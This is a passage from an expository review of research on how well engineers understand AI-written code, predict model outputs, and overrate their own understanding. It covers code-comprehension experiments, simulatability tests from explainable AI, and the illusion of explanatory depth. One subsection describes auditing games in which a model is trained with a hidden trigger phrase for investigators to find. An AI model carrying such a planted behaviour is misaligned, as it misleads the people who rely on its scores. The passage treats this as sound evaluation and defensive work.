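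If the difference is mostly due to memory, it might disappear as everyone forgets the details. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students immediately after programming and again 48 hours later. They analysed the results of 55 undergraduates at the University of New South Wales, who had 30 minutes for three short exercises in C. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 and the other used web search without AI. Three markers, who didn't know which group a student was in, graded the answers to ten open-ended questions about the work.

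| Score | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Both differences in recall are statistically significant. The researchers found no significant difference in how fast the groups forgot, which suggests that the gap had formed by the end of the session. Some ChatGPT users later forgot exact code, which the overall scores don't reflect. The share of ChatGPT users who couldn't recall a single line rose from 24% to 41%, while in the other group it stayed at 4%. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance.

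ChatGPT users also finished sooner, after 16 minutes on average compared with 24, so the experiment can't separate the effect of letting AI write the code from the effect of spending less time on it. For a company deciding how its engineers should work, the two effects occur together anyway. But testing whether AI-written code is harder to remember would require giving both groups the same amount of time with the finished program. The second test repeated the questions from the first, which may have helped both groups remember the answers.

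### Extending the code after the agent has gone

People can forget the names in a program and still be able to change it. After the questions, Balepur and colleagues gave the students 20 minutes to add another way of winning, colour the players' symbols and create a reset button. Nobody could use the agent, but everyone had the chatbot that helped with syntax, so the students had some help but still had to write the changes. Only 16% said they had expected such a task.

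Former agent users did about as well as the others, scoring an estimated 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers estimated that agent users gained about 18 points from starting with a more complete website and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. The remaining difference of about 6 points in their favor had no identified cause and was not statistically significant.

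This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the comparison of the groups. The researchers randomly assigned only the tools, so students who scored well on the comprehension questions may have been better programmers in ways that the short background quiz missed. The marking also linked the two tasks. For example, a game without working turns automatically failed the rules about the colour of the symbols, however well the student understood the page. Agent users were less likely to start with such gaps.

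Giving everyone an equally complete program would solve this problem, but the students would no longer be extending their own code. A company would face the same choice if it tested Ana and Ben on programs they had each built with an agent, because their scores would depend partly on how good the agent's code was.

### Existing code and unfamiliar libraries

Most engineers spend much of their time on code written before they arrived. Qiao and Haque (2025), in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, asked 18 graduate students to add two features to part of a sports analytics application, 3,818 lines long. The students added one feature without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code and answers questions in the editor. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the existing code, such as which function to inspect for a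 given bug. Oertel and colleagues report that a later version of the study has 15 participants, possibly because the researchers left out three of the original 18 who came from a pilot.

The students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 software tests with Copilot and 3.9 without it. Their comprehension scores were 7.2 out of 13 points with Copilot and 7.9 without, which is not a significant difference, but Copilot may still have affected comprehension. If each student's two scores correlated at about 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 2.1 points worse with Copilot to 0.7 points better. All the students also worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent a session with the application when they began using it. That experience could have hidden a loss of understanding, although tiredness could have lowered their scores with Copilot.

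The study by Alakmeh and colleagues mentioned earlier also found no major difference in comprehension between the groups with and without AI. With 21 participants, it could have missed a moderate effect. The average also hid the difficulties of developers who let the AI direct them.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what developers learned from working with a Python library that was new to them. According to Oertel and colleagues, among the 52 developers, those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. The loss was greatest among people who had delegated the writing of code. A library is a collection of ready-made code that can be used in many programs, so the quiz measured knowledge that the developers could take to another project. A person could have that knowledge without understanding the program they had just made with the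 library, and the reverse is also possible.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the six experiments by what people worked with and what the researchers tested.

| Study | Participants | AI help | Comparison | Subject of the test | Scores with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent that edits files | Chatbot for syntax | Own website | Lower on three of four kinds of question |
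| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Chat model | No AI | Own short methods | Slower to find faults |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | ChatGPT | Web search | Own short programs | Lower recall, both times |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | AI assistance | No AI | New library | Lower |
| Qiao and Haque | 18 students | Copilot | No AI, web search allowed | Existing application | No significant difference |
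| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 people | AI assistance | No AI | Comprehension and transfer tasks | No major difference |

One likely reason is that some tests covered code the participants had produced themselves or with AI, while others covered an application other people had written. Someone who writes a program by hand makes every decision in it and has to remember many of them to finish. If an agent makes those decisions, the person may never learn about them. In an existing application, other people have already made the decisions, so even an engineer working without AI has to read the code to learn about them. Adding a small feature may require so little reading that people understand the application poorly with or without AI. The students who worked on the sports application got only 61% of the points even without Copilot. However, the two studies that found no clear difference are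 also the smallest, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

The comparison groups also matter. The chatbot group had less AI help than its comparison group in the website experiment, but more in the fault-finding experiment. The website chatbot gave students a few generic lines that they had to adapt, while the fault-finding chatbot could write the whole method. The experiments differed in how much of the program people had to write themselves, so the tool's name alone doesn't explain why chatbots appear to help comprehension in one and harm it in the other.

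The models were also weaker than those now in use, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the results. In one of the three fault-finding tasks, a grade calculator, Qwen3-32B failed all ten times when the researchers gave it only the task description. Participants who did that task with the model had to work out what was wrong, and several said that making mistakes had helped them know where to look later. A better model would have spared them that work, but they might then have understood the code less well. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might also produce code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to follow.

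### Ways of working that went with better scores

Within the AI groups, people who stayed closer to the code tended to understand it better. In the website experiment, agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, which was still below the average for chatbot users. Agent users who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%, while those who pasted them in averaged 65%.

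Oertel and colleagues found something similar in the methods produced with AI. Participants took longer to find each fault if more of their final code came from the model, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. The effect was strongest when both were true. Oertel and colleagues also report that, in the later version of the Copilot study, students who frequently checked the results of their work had higher comprehension scores.

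Participants chose how they worked, so none of these findings shows that a way of working caused the better scores. The students who reviewed each file had also scored higher on the background quiz, 71% compared with 60%. The pattern remained after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure everything that makes someone a good programmer. Understanding may also affect how people work, because those who understand the code find it easier to write technical prompts and know what to check.

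The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest score for any style of prompting, although their background scores were the highest. Perhaps they asked because they were already confused. The explanations may also have been poor. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) reviewed 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* and concluded that AI tools often gave inaccurate or unclear explanations of code. The student scores don't justify advising engineers never to ask for explanations, because six people are too few to support a conclusion. The groups also overlap, since most students used more than one style.

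Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning how participants work with the AI. For example, they could give everyone the same agent and require a random half to predict the effect of each change before accepting it. If that half later scored higher on a comprehension test, the requirement would be a likely cause.

### What participants thought they understood

Participants in these experiments had some idea of how much they understood. Agent users in the website experiment rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. They still preferred the agent for new tasks because it was quick and easy to use.

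In the fault-finding experiment, 33 people rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the code they had written themselves and the code they had produced with AI. Twelve rated their understanding of their own code higher, three rated their understanding of the AI-produced code higher, and 18 rated the two equally. A rating one point higher was associated with about 20% less time per fault. The ratings were therefore somewhat related to performance, but more than half of the participants reported no difference in understanding, even though the group as a whole performed differently on the two pieces of code.

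A sense of ownership may affect how much care people take with code, but measuring it can't replace a comprehension test. Ana could reasonably regard the pipeline as hers because she decided what it should do, and still be unable to explain `dedup.py`. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students who used ChatGPT attributed 45% of their submitted code to themselves, compared with 81% in the web search group. *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) studies whether people feel that code written with AI is theirs.

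### People and systems that researchers have yet to test

Most participants in these six experiments were students. Some of Oertel's participants were professional developers, and Shen and Tamkin also tested developers. But none of the experiments measured how well engineers understood a production system they were responsible for. Such engineers know more about the purpose and history of their system than a student knows about an exercise. They also have more to keep track of, and may have less time to read what an agent writes.

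The sports application was small by industrial standards, at under 4,000 lines, and most of the other tasks involved a few short files or a single method. People can reread a short method in a minute or two, so they can quickly fill any gap in their understanding. In Oertel's experiment, AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults, although people also missed more faults. We can't infer from this how long it would take to find a fault in a large system that agents had been extending for a year.

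The agent in the website experiment worked on three files, and its users sent it about six prompts on average. Current agents can make far larger changes between instructions, which leaves more for a person to review at once. The longest gap between programming and testing was 48 hours, but Storey's students ran into trouble in the eighth week of their project, after many changes had built on one another. To detect that kind of loss of understanding, researchers would have to test the same team repeatedly over months, with new questions each time.

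## Predicting what an AI model will do

When Ben takes a test on `dedup.py`, the examiner can settle any dispute by pointing to the line that decides the answer, but a trained model has no such line. Suppose `quality.py` gets its scores from a small trained model, and the team calls a page good if it scores above 0.5. The file only loads the model and passes it the page, so reading the file won't tell Ben how the model will score a page of recipes. To test him, an examiner has to show him pages, ask which ones will score above 0.5, and run the model to mark his answers.

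A prediction in such a test is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Ben may be an excellent judge of web pages and still do badly because he doesn't expect the model's mistakes. Many language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the examiner has to either choose settings that make the answer repeat or ask Ben how often each answer will occur.

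Most of these tests come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations partly because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation can be a heat map over a photograph, a list of influential words, or a few sentences that a language model writes about its own answer. Researchers in this field mostly want to grade the explanation rather than the person reading it, much as code comprehension researchers usually want to grade the code.

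### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their actual work, and researchers check whether their work improves. Chen, for example, might use explanations of the quality scores to find out why last night's training set filled up with advertising. In human-grounded evaluation, participants, who are often lay people, do a simpler task, such as predicting the scores of a few dozen pages. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a property of the model, such as how many features it uses, and assume, based on earlier experiments, that people understand models with fewer features better.

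Those earlier experiments are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a title or abstract suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues also cite a smaller review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five involved users. Many of the 128 tests were weak. For example, some researchers only asked people whether they found the explanation clear.

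### Measuring the gain from an explanation

A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its output. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tests of this. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output and say what would have to change to produce a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) made the second task a prediction too. Researchers alter the input, and people predict the model's output for the altered version. Later studies of language models have used this form, which is much easier to score.

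Accuracy A is the share of test inputs on which the person's prediction matches the model's output. The gain from an explanation is

gain = A with the explanation − A without it.

Neither accuracy means much until we know what a person could score without any knowledge of the model. Suppose Ben ignores the model and gives his own opinion of each page, which is right with probability a. If the model is right on a share q of the test pages, and Ben is equally reliable on all of them, his expected score is

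aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With a = 0.9 and q = 0.8, he scores 74% and appears to know the model well. Hase and Bansal avoided this by choosing test items so that the model was right on exactly half. This makes q = 0.5, so the formula gives 50% for every value of a, the same as tossing a coin.

Suppose Ben scores 56% on 100 pages balanced in this way, then 65% after studying explanations of other pages. His final score is 15 points above guessing, but he started 6 points above it, so he gained 9 points. If the examiner instead prints an explanation beside each test page, such as "the words *free* and *click* lowered the score to 0.2", Ben can read the number, answer "poor" and get every page right. His gain rises to 44 points, although he would still score 56% on pages without explanations. To avoid revealing the answers this way, Hase and Bansal explained some inputs and tested people on others.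 Three earlier studies had used the same items for both.

Some leaks are harder to spot. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied tests in which language models stand in for people. In one task, the language models had to predict how a classifier would sort short biographies by occupation. The test designers had replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" so that the language models couldn't answer just by working out the occupation themselves. Poché and colleagues then added a sham explanation that linked each label to its occupation. This explanation beat every genuine method, though it contained no information about how the classifier decides.

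They also found that balancing the items doesn't always bring the accuracy of predicting from one's own opinion down to 50%. With the real names visible and no examples or explanations, the stand-ins scored above 70% on several balanced datasets, so they must have matched the classifier on at least 40% of the items it got wrong. Ben might have the same advantage if he and the quality model misjudge the same well-written spam.

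### Experiments on simple models

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two small models, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The researchers collected 2,166 responses on five kinds of explanation.

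Only two of the gains were statistically significant. The first came from LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input and shows which features pushed the output up or down. It raised accuracy on the income model by 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20. The second came from showing people the stored example that the model treats as most similar, which raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points. But the researchers made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The intervals are also wide enough that the other methods may have produced useful gains.

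Students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7, but higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. A company therefore can't learn whether explanations help its engineers by asking the engineers.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that everyone in that experiment worked first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have caused some of the improvement. If so, the gains from the explanations were even smaller than reported. They assigned different people to each condition and removed the explanations before every test. They recruited 1,150 participants online and, after excluding careless ones, analysed about 240 for each of three image classifiers. Participants saw heat maps marking the parts of a picture that had most influenced the classifier. The figures below are averages over three rounds of testing.

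| Classifier | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with the best heat map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, decided largely by the background | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Two plant families, from their leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox, half of the pictures misclassified | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Colin and colleagues report the ratio of the two accuracies rather than the difference, which makes gains from a low starting point look larger. A rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.5, while a rise from 80% to 100% gives 1.25.

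The heat maps helped most with the husky classifier, which the researchers had deliberately trained on pictures where the background predicted the animal. A patch of colour over the snow is enough to show that the classifier relies on the background. None of the six kinds of heat map helped on the fox task, which was designed to represent understanding a model's failures. Colin's team suspects that heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not what it detects there. If the ears are highlighted on both species, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. This explanation fits the results, but three classifiers are too few to confirm it.

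### Easier to predict, no easier to correct

People usually want to predict a model so that they can tell when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who predict a model better also notice its mistakes better, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw a version with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights. For ordinary apartments, both versions gave the same rounded prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

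In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately. But they did not follow the predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

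The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. Many of those without the weights had apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, which left them with a more sensible idea of the price.

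The effect appeared again in a second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the layout was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The experiments show that a good score for predicting a model is weak evidence that someone will notice its errors, even when the model is simple enough to work out by hand, but they don't show that transparency always makes mistakes harder to catch. An examiner who cares about errors should include some among the test cases and see who corrects them.

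### Predicting language models

A language model can respond to almost any question and explain itself fluently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether those explanations help people predict what the model will do. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

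Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each phase had 700 predictions, so if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about −3 to 7 points. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. For people, the improvement in accuracy was small, and accuracy fell slightly on one of the seven kinds of altered question, although Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent.

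The kind of alteration affected accuracy more than the explanation did. When the alteration added background facts to a question, volunteers predicted 76% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 82% with one. When it reversed an assumption, as in "if there were no king of France but a president instead", they predicted only 36% without an explanation and 40% with one, which is worse than guessing. One reason, judging by the volunteers' notes, may be that many expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, a rule that works well for small changes but badly when an assumption is reversed.

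Because testing people is slow, researchers often have another language model make the predictions. That model agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of the questions they answered, so its results are a poor guide to what people would predict. Such experiments can still show what kind of information an explanation contains. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini the step-by-step reasoning that three small models had produced while answering questions about a passage. Reasoning from one of these models, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers to other questions by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

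Engineers often need to predict whether a model will succeed at a task, rather than its exact answer. How hard the task looks to a person may be an unreliable guide. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, on mathematics and coding problems, the difficulty encoded in a model's internal activity differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. Experience with similar tasks may not help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that performance varies greatly even between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset.

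Engineers also can't just ask the model whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 Python tasks, with any step-by-step reasoning switched off, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. These three papers tested models, not people, so they give reason to expect that people will find a model's success hard to predict, but they don't establish how well people predict it.

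### Searching for a planted behaviour

A prediction test on randomly chosen inputs can miss the behaviour people most need to know about. Suppose the quality model gives a top score to any page containing a certain phrase, and one page in 1,000 contains it. A test of 100 random pages has about a 10% chance of including such a page, so someone who doesn't know the phrase has this effect could still get full marks.

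In a fault discovery test, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and records what it is. Investigators then receive the model, and perhaps some tools for examining it, and try to identify the behaviour. Because the first team knows the answer, it can mark the reports and time the search. It should also include some unaltered models. If five of ten models are altered and investigators report a fault in all ten, they have flagged every altered model but still don't know which models to trust. The score should therefore count false alarms as well as hits, and a report should count as a hit only if it names the right behaviour.

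The husky classifier comes from an early version of this test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to rely on the background, and asked people whether they trusted it, both before and after showing them explanations. The explanations helped people detect the problem. Colin and colleagues also cite a later study with artificial images, in which the researchers knew which features biased the classifier. None of the explanations in that study helped people identify those features.

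Investigators looking for a planted behaviour know that there may be something to find, which engineers in ordinary work often don't. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, because its designers had to be able to describe it. Success shows that a team can find faults of that kind with those tools and that much time, but not that it understands the rest of the model. An investigator may also find the phrase that triggers the behaviour by trying thousands of pages, without learning why the model responds to it.

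### Whether prediction shows understanding

Colin and colleagues hold that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output. But Ana could predict what `dedup.py` would do without being able to explain it, and some forecasts take even less knowledge. Suppose the company has retrained the quality model three times, doubling the training data each time, and the four versions agreed with human raters on 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% of pages. Ana draws a line through these figures and forecasts 90% for the next version. She may well be right without knowing how the model reads a page.

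Her forecast is about an average, though, and simulatability tests require predictions about individual inputs. She can't use the trend line to predict which pages the next version will misjudge. If she has noticed that the model gives high scores to pages with long sentences, she may predict most individual scores correctly, even if the model responds to something that usually accompanies long sentences, such as a large vocabulary. Counterfactual questions can show whether sentence length or vocabulary affects the score, and whether Ana knows which. The examiner splits the long sentences of a high-scoring page, keeps the vocabulary the same, and asks Ana to predict the new score. If she expects a sharp drop and the score stays high, she had noticed a pattern in the pages but was wrong about what the model uses.

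Predicting the effect of every possible edit is a reasonable standard of full understanding for someone who only uses the model's scores. It is less convincing for an engineer who has to remove an unwanted behaviour, because knowing what each edit does gives little guidance on what to change in the model or its training data. An examiner also couldn't test Ana on every possible edit.

People may also fail to predict a model's output even when they understand how it works. In the first two apartment experiments, people who could see all eight weights made the largest errors in guessing the model's output, although they had everything they needed to calculate it. They may have understood that the model adds up weighted features but been unable to do the sum in their heads. Giving them a calculator would show whether the arithmetic was the problem.

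Prediction is therefore good evidence of understanding only where cheaper methods fail. An examiner can work out in advance what a person would score by giving their own opinion, by assuming that the model repeats its previous answer, or by following a familiar pattern, and then count only what exceeds the best of these:

credit = A of the person − highest A of any shortcut.

Suppose Ana predicts 78 of 100 edited pages correctly. She would have scored 50 by giving her own opinion of the pages, 60 by repeating the original label, and 74 by applying the rule about long sentences. Her score is only 4 points above the best of these shortcuts, and with 100 pages a difference that small could easily be chance. A better test would include more pages on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Ana might still be using a shortcut that the examiner didn't think of, so the examiner should also ask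 her how she reached her answers.

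## Explaining a design, and how far engineers overrate their understanding

If Ana explains how she reached her predictions, the examiner needs a way to score her explanation. Explanations are harder to score than predictions because nobody can check them by running the system, and a fluent speaker can sound better informed than a hesitant one. Asking engineers to rate their own understanding is no substitute, because people tend to believe they can explain how something works until someone asks them to. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

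### Scoring an explanation

Ben could answer "What does `run.py` do?" from the documentation, but if the examiner asks why `run.py` sorts pages by quality before removing duplicates rather than after, he has to compare the design with an alternative that doesn't exist. The examiner should write the rubric, the list of points that earn marks, before hearing any answers, because a confident answer may otherwise influence what the examiner counts as correct.

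| Point worth one mark | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| `dedup.py` removes whichever matching page comes later | Page B matches A and C, but A and C don't match each other. Which pages stay? |
| Sorting first means that the better copy comes earlier and stays | Which copy stays if both have the same score? |
| Another design is possible, such as having `dedup.py` compare the scores itself, but it has a cost | What would go wrong if a new quality model gave the best pages the lowest scores? |
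| Without the sort, worse copies stay and no error message appears | Would the counts in the nightly report reveal this? |

Ben could earn all four marks by memorising an answer that an agent wrote for him. The follow-up questions make this harder if he answers them in conversation and without AI. The answer to the question about pages A, B and C depends on whether the file still compares new pages with ones it has already removed, which a general account of the design would probably leave out. The examiner can check Ben's answer by running the file. If Ben gets full marks for his explanation and none for the follow-ups, he has probably memorised the explanation without understanding the design. To keep the test fair, the examiner can draw the follow-ups at random from a list that colleagues have already tried.

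Even if nobody recorded why the agent added the sort, Ben can still say what it achieves. The rubric should give credit for that, but not for a guess about the history. If the examiner asks who rejected the alternatives, "nobody wrote it down" may deserve full marks.

At least two people should then mark the answers independently. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) trained five undergraduates to score participants' written explanations on the same seven-point scale the participants had used to rate themselves, so the researchers could subtract one score from the other. For a data pipeline, the graders would also need to know the system well enough to notice a plausible mistake.

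The formula for Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement mentioned earlier, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each pass 35 of 50 answers and agree on 40 of them. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Two people who each passed 70% of answers at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of them, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Graders can also agree because they both favour polished prose. The examiner can check for this by adding an agent's answer to the set, unlabelled. If it gets full marks, the rubric can't distinguish people who understand the design from people who copied an explanation of it.

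### Rate, explain, rate again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
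3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the original scale.

The average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, based on an effect size of 0.49 that Johnson and colleagues later calculated using data from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies. If the first ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating afterwards would have been in the bottom third of them. This is a moderate drop, so people had overrated themselves but did not conclude that they knew nothing.

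People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. Keil (2003) describes the illusion as occurring mainly for explanations. One likely reason is that people can easily tell whether they know a country's capital, but not whether an explanation is complete, because each part has a mechanism of its own. People also get more practice at retelling films than at explaining how zips work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Ben could make a similar mistake with the pipeline, because he can name all ten files and start a run, which may feel like knowing how the files work.

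The size of the drop is a poor measure of what a person doesn't know about a particular item. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who explained one thing then lowered their ratings for others. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. If Chen struggles to explain `dedup.py` and then lowers his rating for `privacy.py`, he has become more modest, but the examiner has learned nothing about how well he understands `privacy.py`.

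### Familiar objects and familiar subjects

Rozenblit and Keil relied mainly on changes in people's ratings. Lawson tested people's knowledge directly in *The science of cycology* (2006). She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing frame, pedals and chain, then to pick the correct version of each from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as a chain around both wheels, which would stop it from steering.

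| Participants | At least one mistake in the drawing | At least one mistake in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 68 cycling enthusiasts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts who could look at a bicycle | 16% | 12% |

The 81 non-experts rated their knowledge at 4.6 out of 7 before drawing a bicycle and 4.5 afterwards, so many people drew one that wouldn't work and barely changed their rating. People who gave themselves higher ratings at first did tend to make fewer mistakes (a correlation of −0.43), but those ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in mistakes.

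People who could see a bicycle did much better. Similarly, if Ana is tested with the code open, she may find answers she didn't already know. Such a test is fine for judging how well she would handle routine maintenance, where she can always look at the code, but it is less useful for judging whether she would notice a bad proposal in a meeting.

The cycling enthusiasts' results suggest that experience helps, but expertise can also make people overconfident. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their college major. Fisher and Keil think this happens because people don't realise how much detail they have forgotten. An engineer who built a pipeline by hand three years ago might overrate her understanding of it for the same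 reason. Ana never learned the details of `dedup.py`, so if she is overconfident about it, the reason must be different, perhaps that the agent's summaries make the file feel familiar.

Responsibility for a system might also make people overrate their understanding of it, but the evidence is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor first found that people overrated their understanding more on topics they thought they ought to understand, but found no direct effect when they later tested 255 students on events in their country's history. Körner and colleagues found that feeling powerful increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion of understanding. These findings don't justify assuming that team leaders overrate their understanding more than other people do.

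### People who use AI explanations, and engineers

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a grid of loan requests. Each cell held one fact about a request, and its colour showed how far that fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants explored the grid, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and then saw their results. A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 took part alone online. The table gives participants' average ratings of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7.

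| Stage | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86. Writing an explanation clearly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, who spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 in the online group. The online group's ratings fell mostly when they saw their marks. The researchers didn't assign people to the two settings at random, so the moderator may not have caused the difference. But if a company only asks engineers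 to type an explanation into a form, that may not correct their overconfidence. Marking some of their answers and showing them the results looks more reliable.

Warren and colleagues also demonstrated the illusion in 2023 among users of a system that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In the experiment by Hong and Roth described earlier, GPT-4's explanations similarly raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to answers from AI could strengthen the illusion, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured whether it happens to engineers who work with coding agents.

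The evidence on engineers is indirect. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the output of interpretability tools at face value and failed to use it effectively to find problems in the data or model. That suggests misplaced trust, but it doesn't compare self-ratings with test scores. In the fault-finding experiment, self-ratings broadly matched performance, although Oertel and colleagues describe one participant who said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen method as an example, not knowing that AI had written it too. None of these researchers asked engineers to rate their understanding of a production system they maintain and explain how it works, and then scored the explanations. A company therefore can't use these results to estimate how far its own engineers overrate themselves.

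### Putting a number on overconfidence

A company can measure this for itself if the ratings and the test use the same scale:

overconfidence = mean self-rating − mean test score.

The simplest way is to describe a ten-question test and ask people beforehand how many questions they expect to get right.

| Engineer | Expected score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | +2 |
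| Ben | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Chen | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.3 | +1.7 |

The mean of 1.7 doesn't show that Chen underrated himself. The three were wrong by an average of 2.3 questions when overestimates and underestimates are counted alike, so both figures are worth reporting.

Luck also affects the differences. Suppose engineers at the company average 7 on this test and its reliability is 0.5. The best estimate of Ben's true score is then 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 6, so about one of his four points of overconfidence is probably bad luck. This regression to the mean also explains part of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves most, though researchers disagree about how much.

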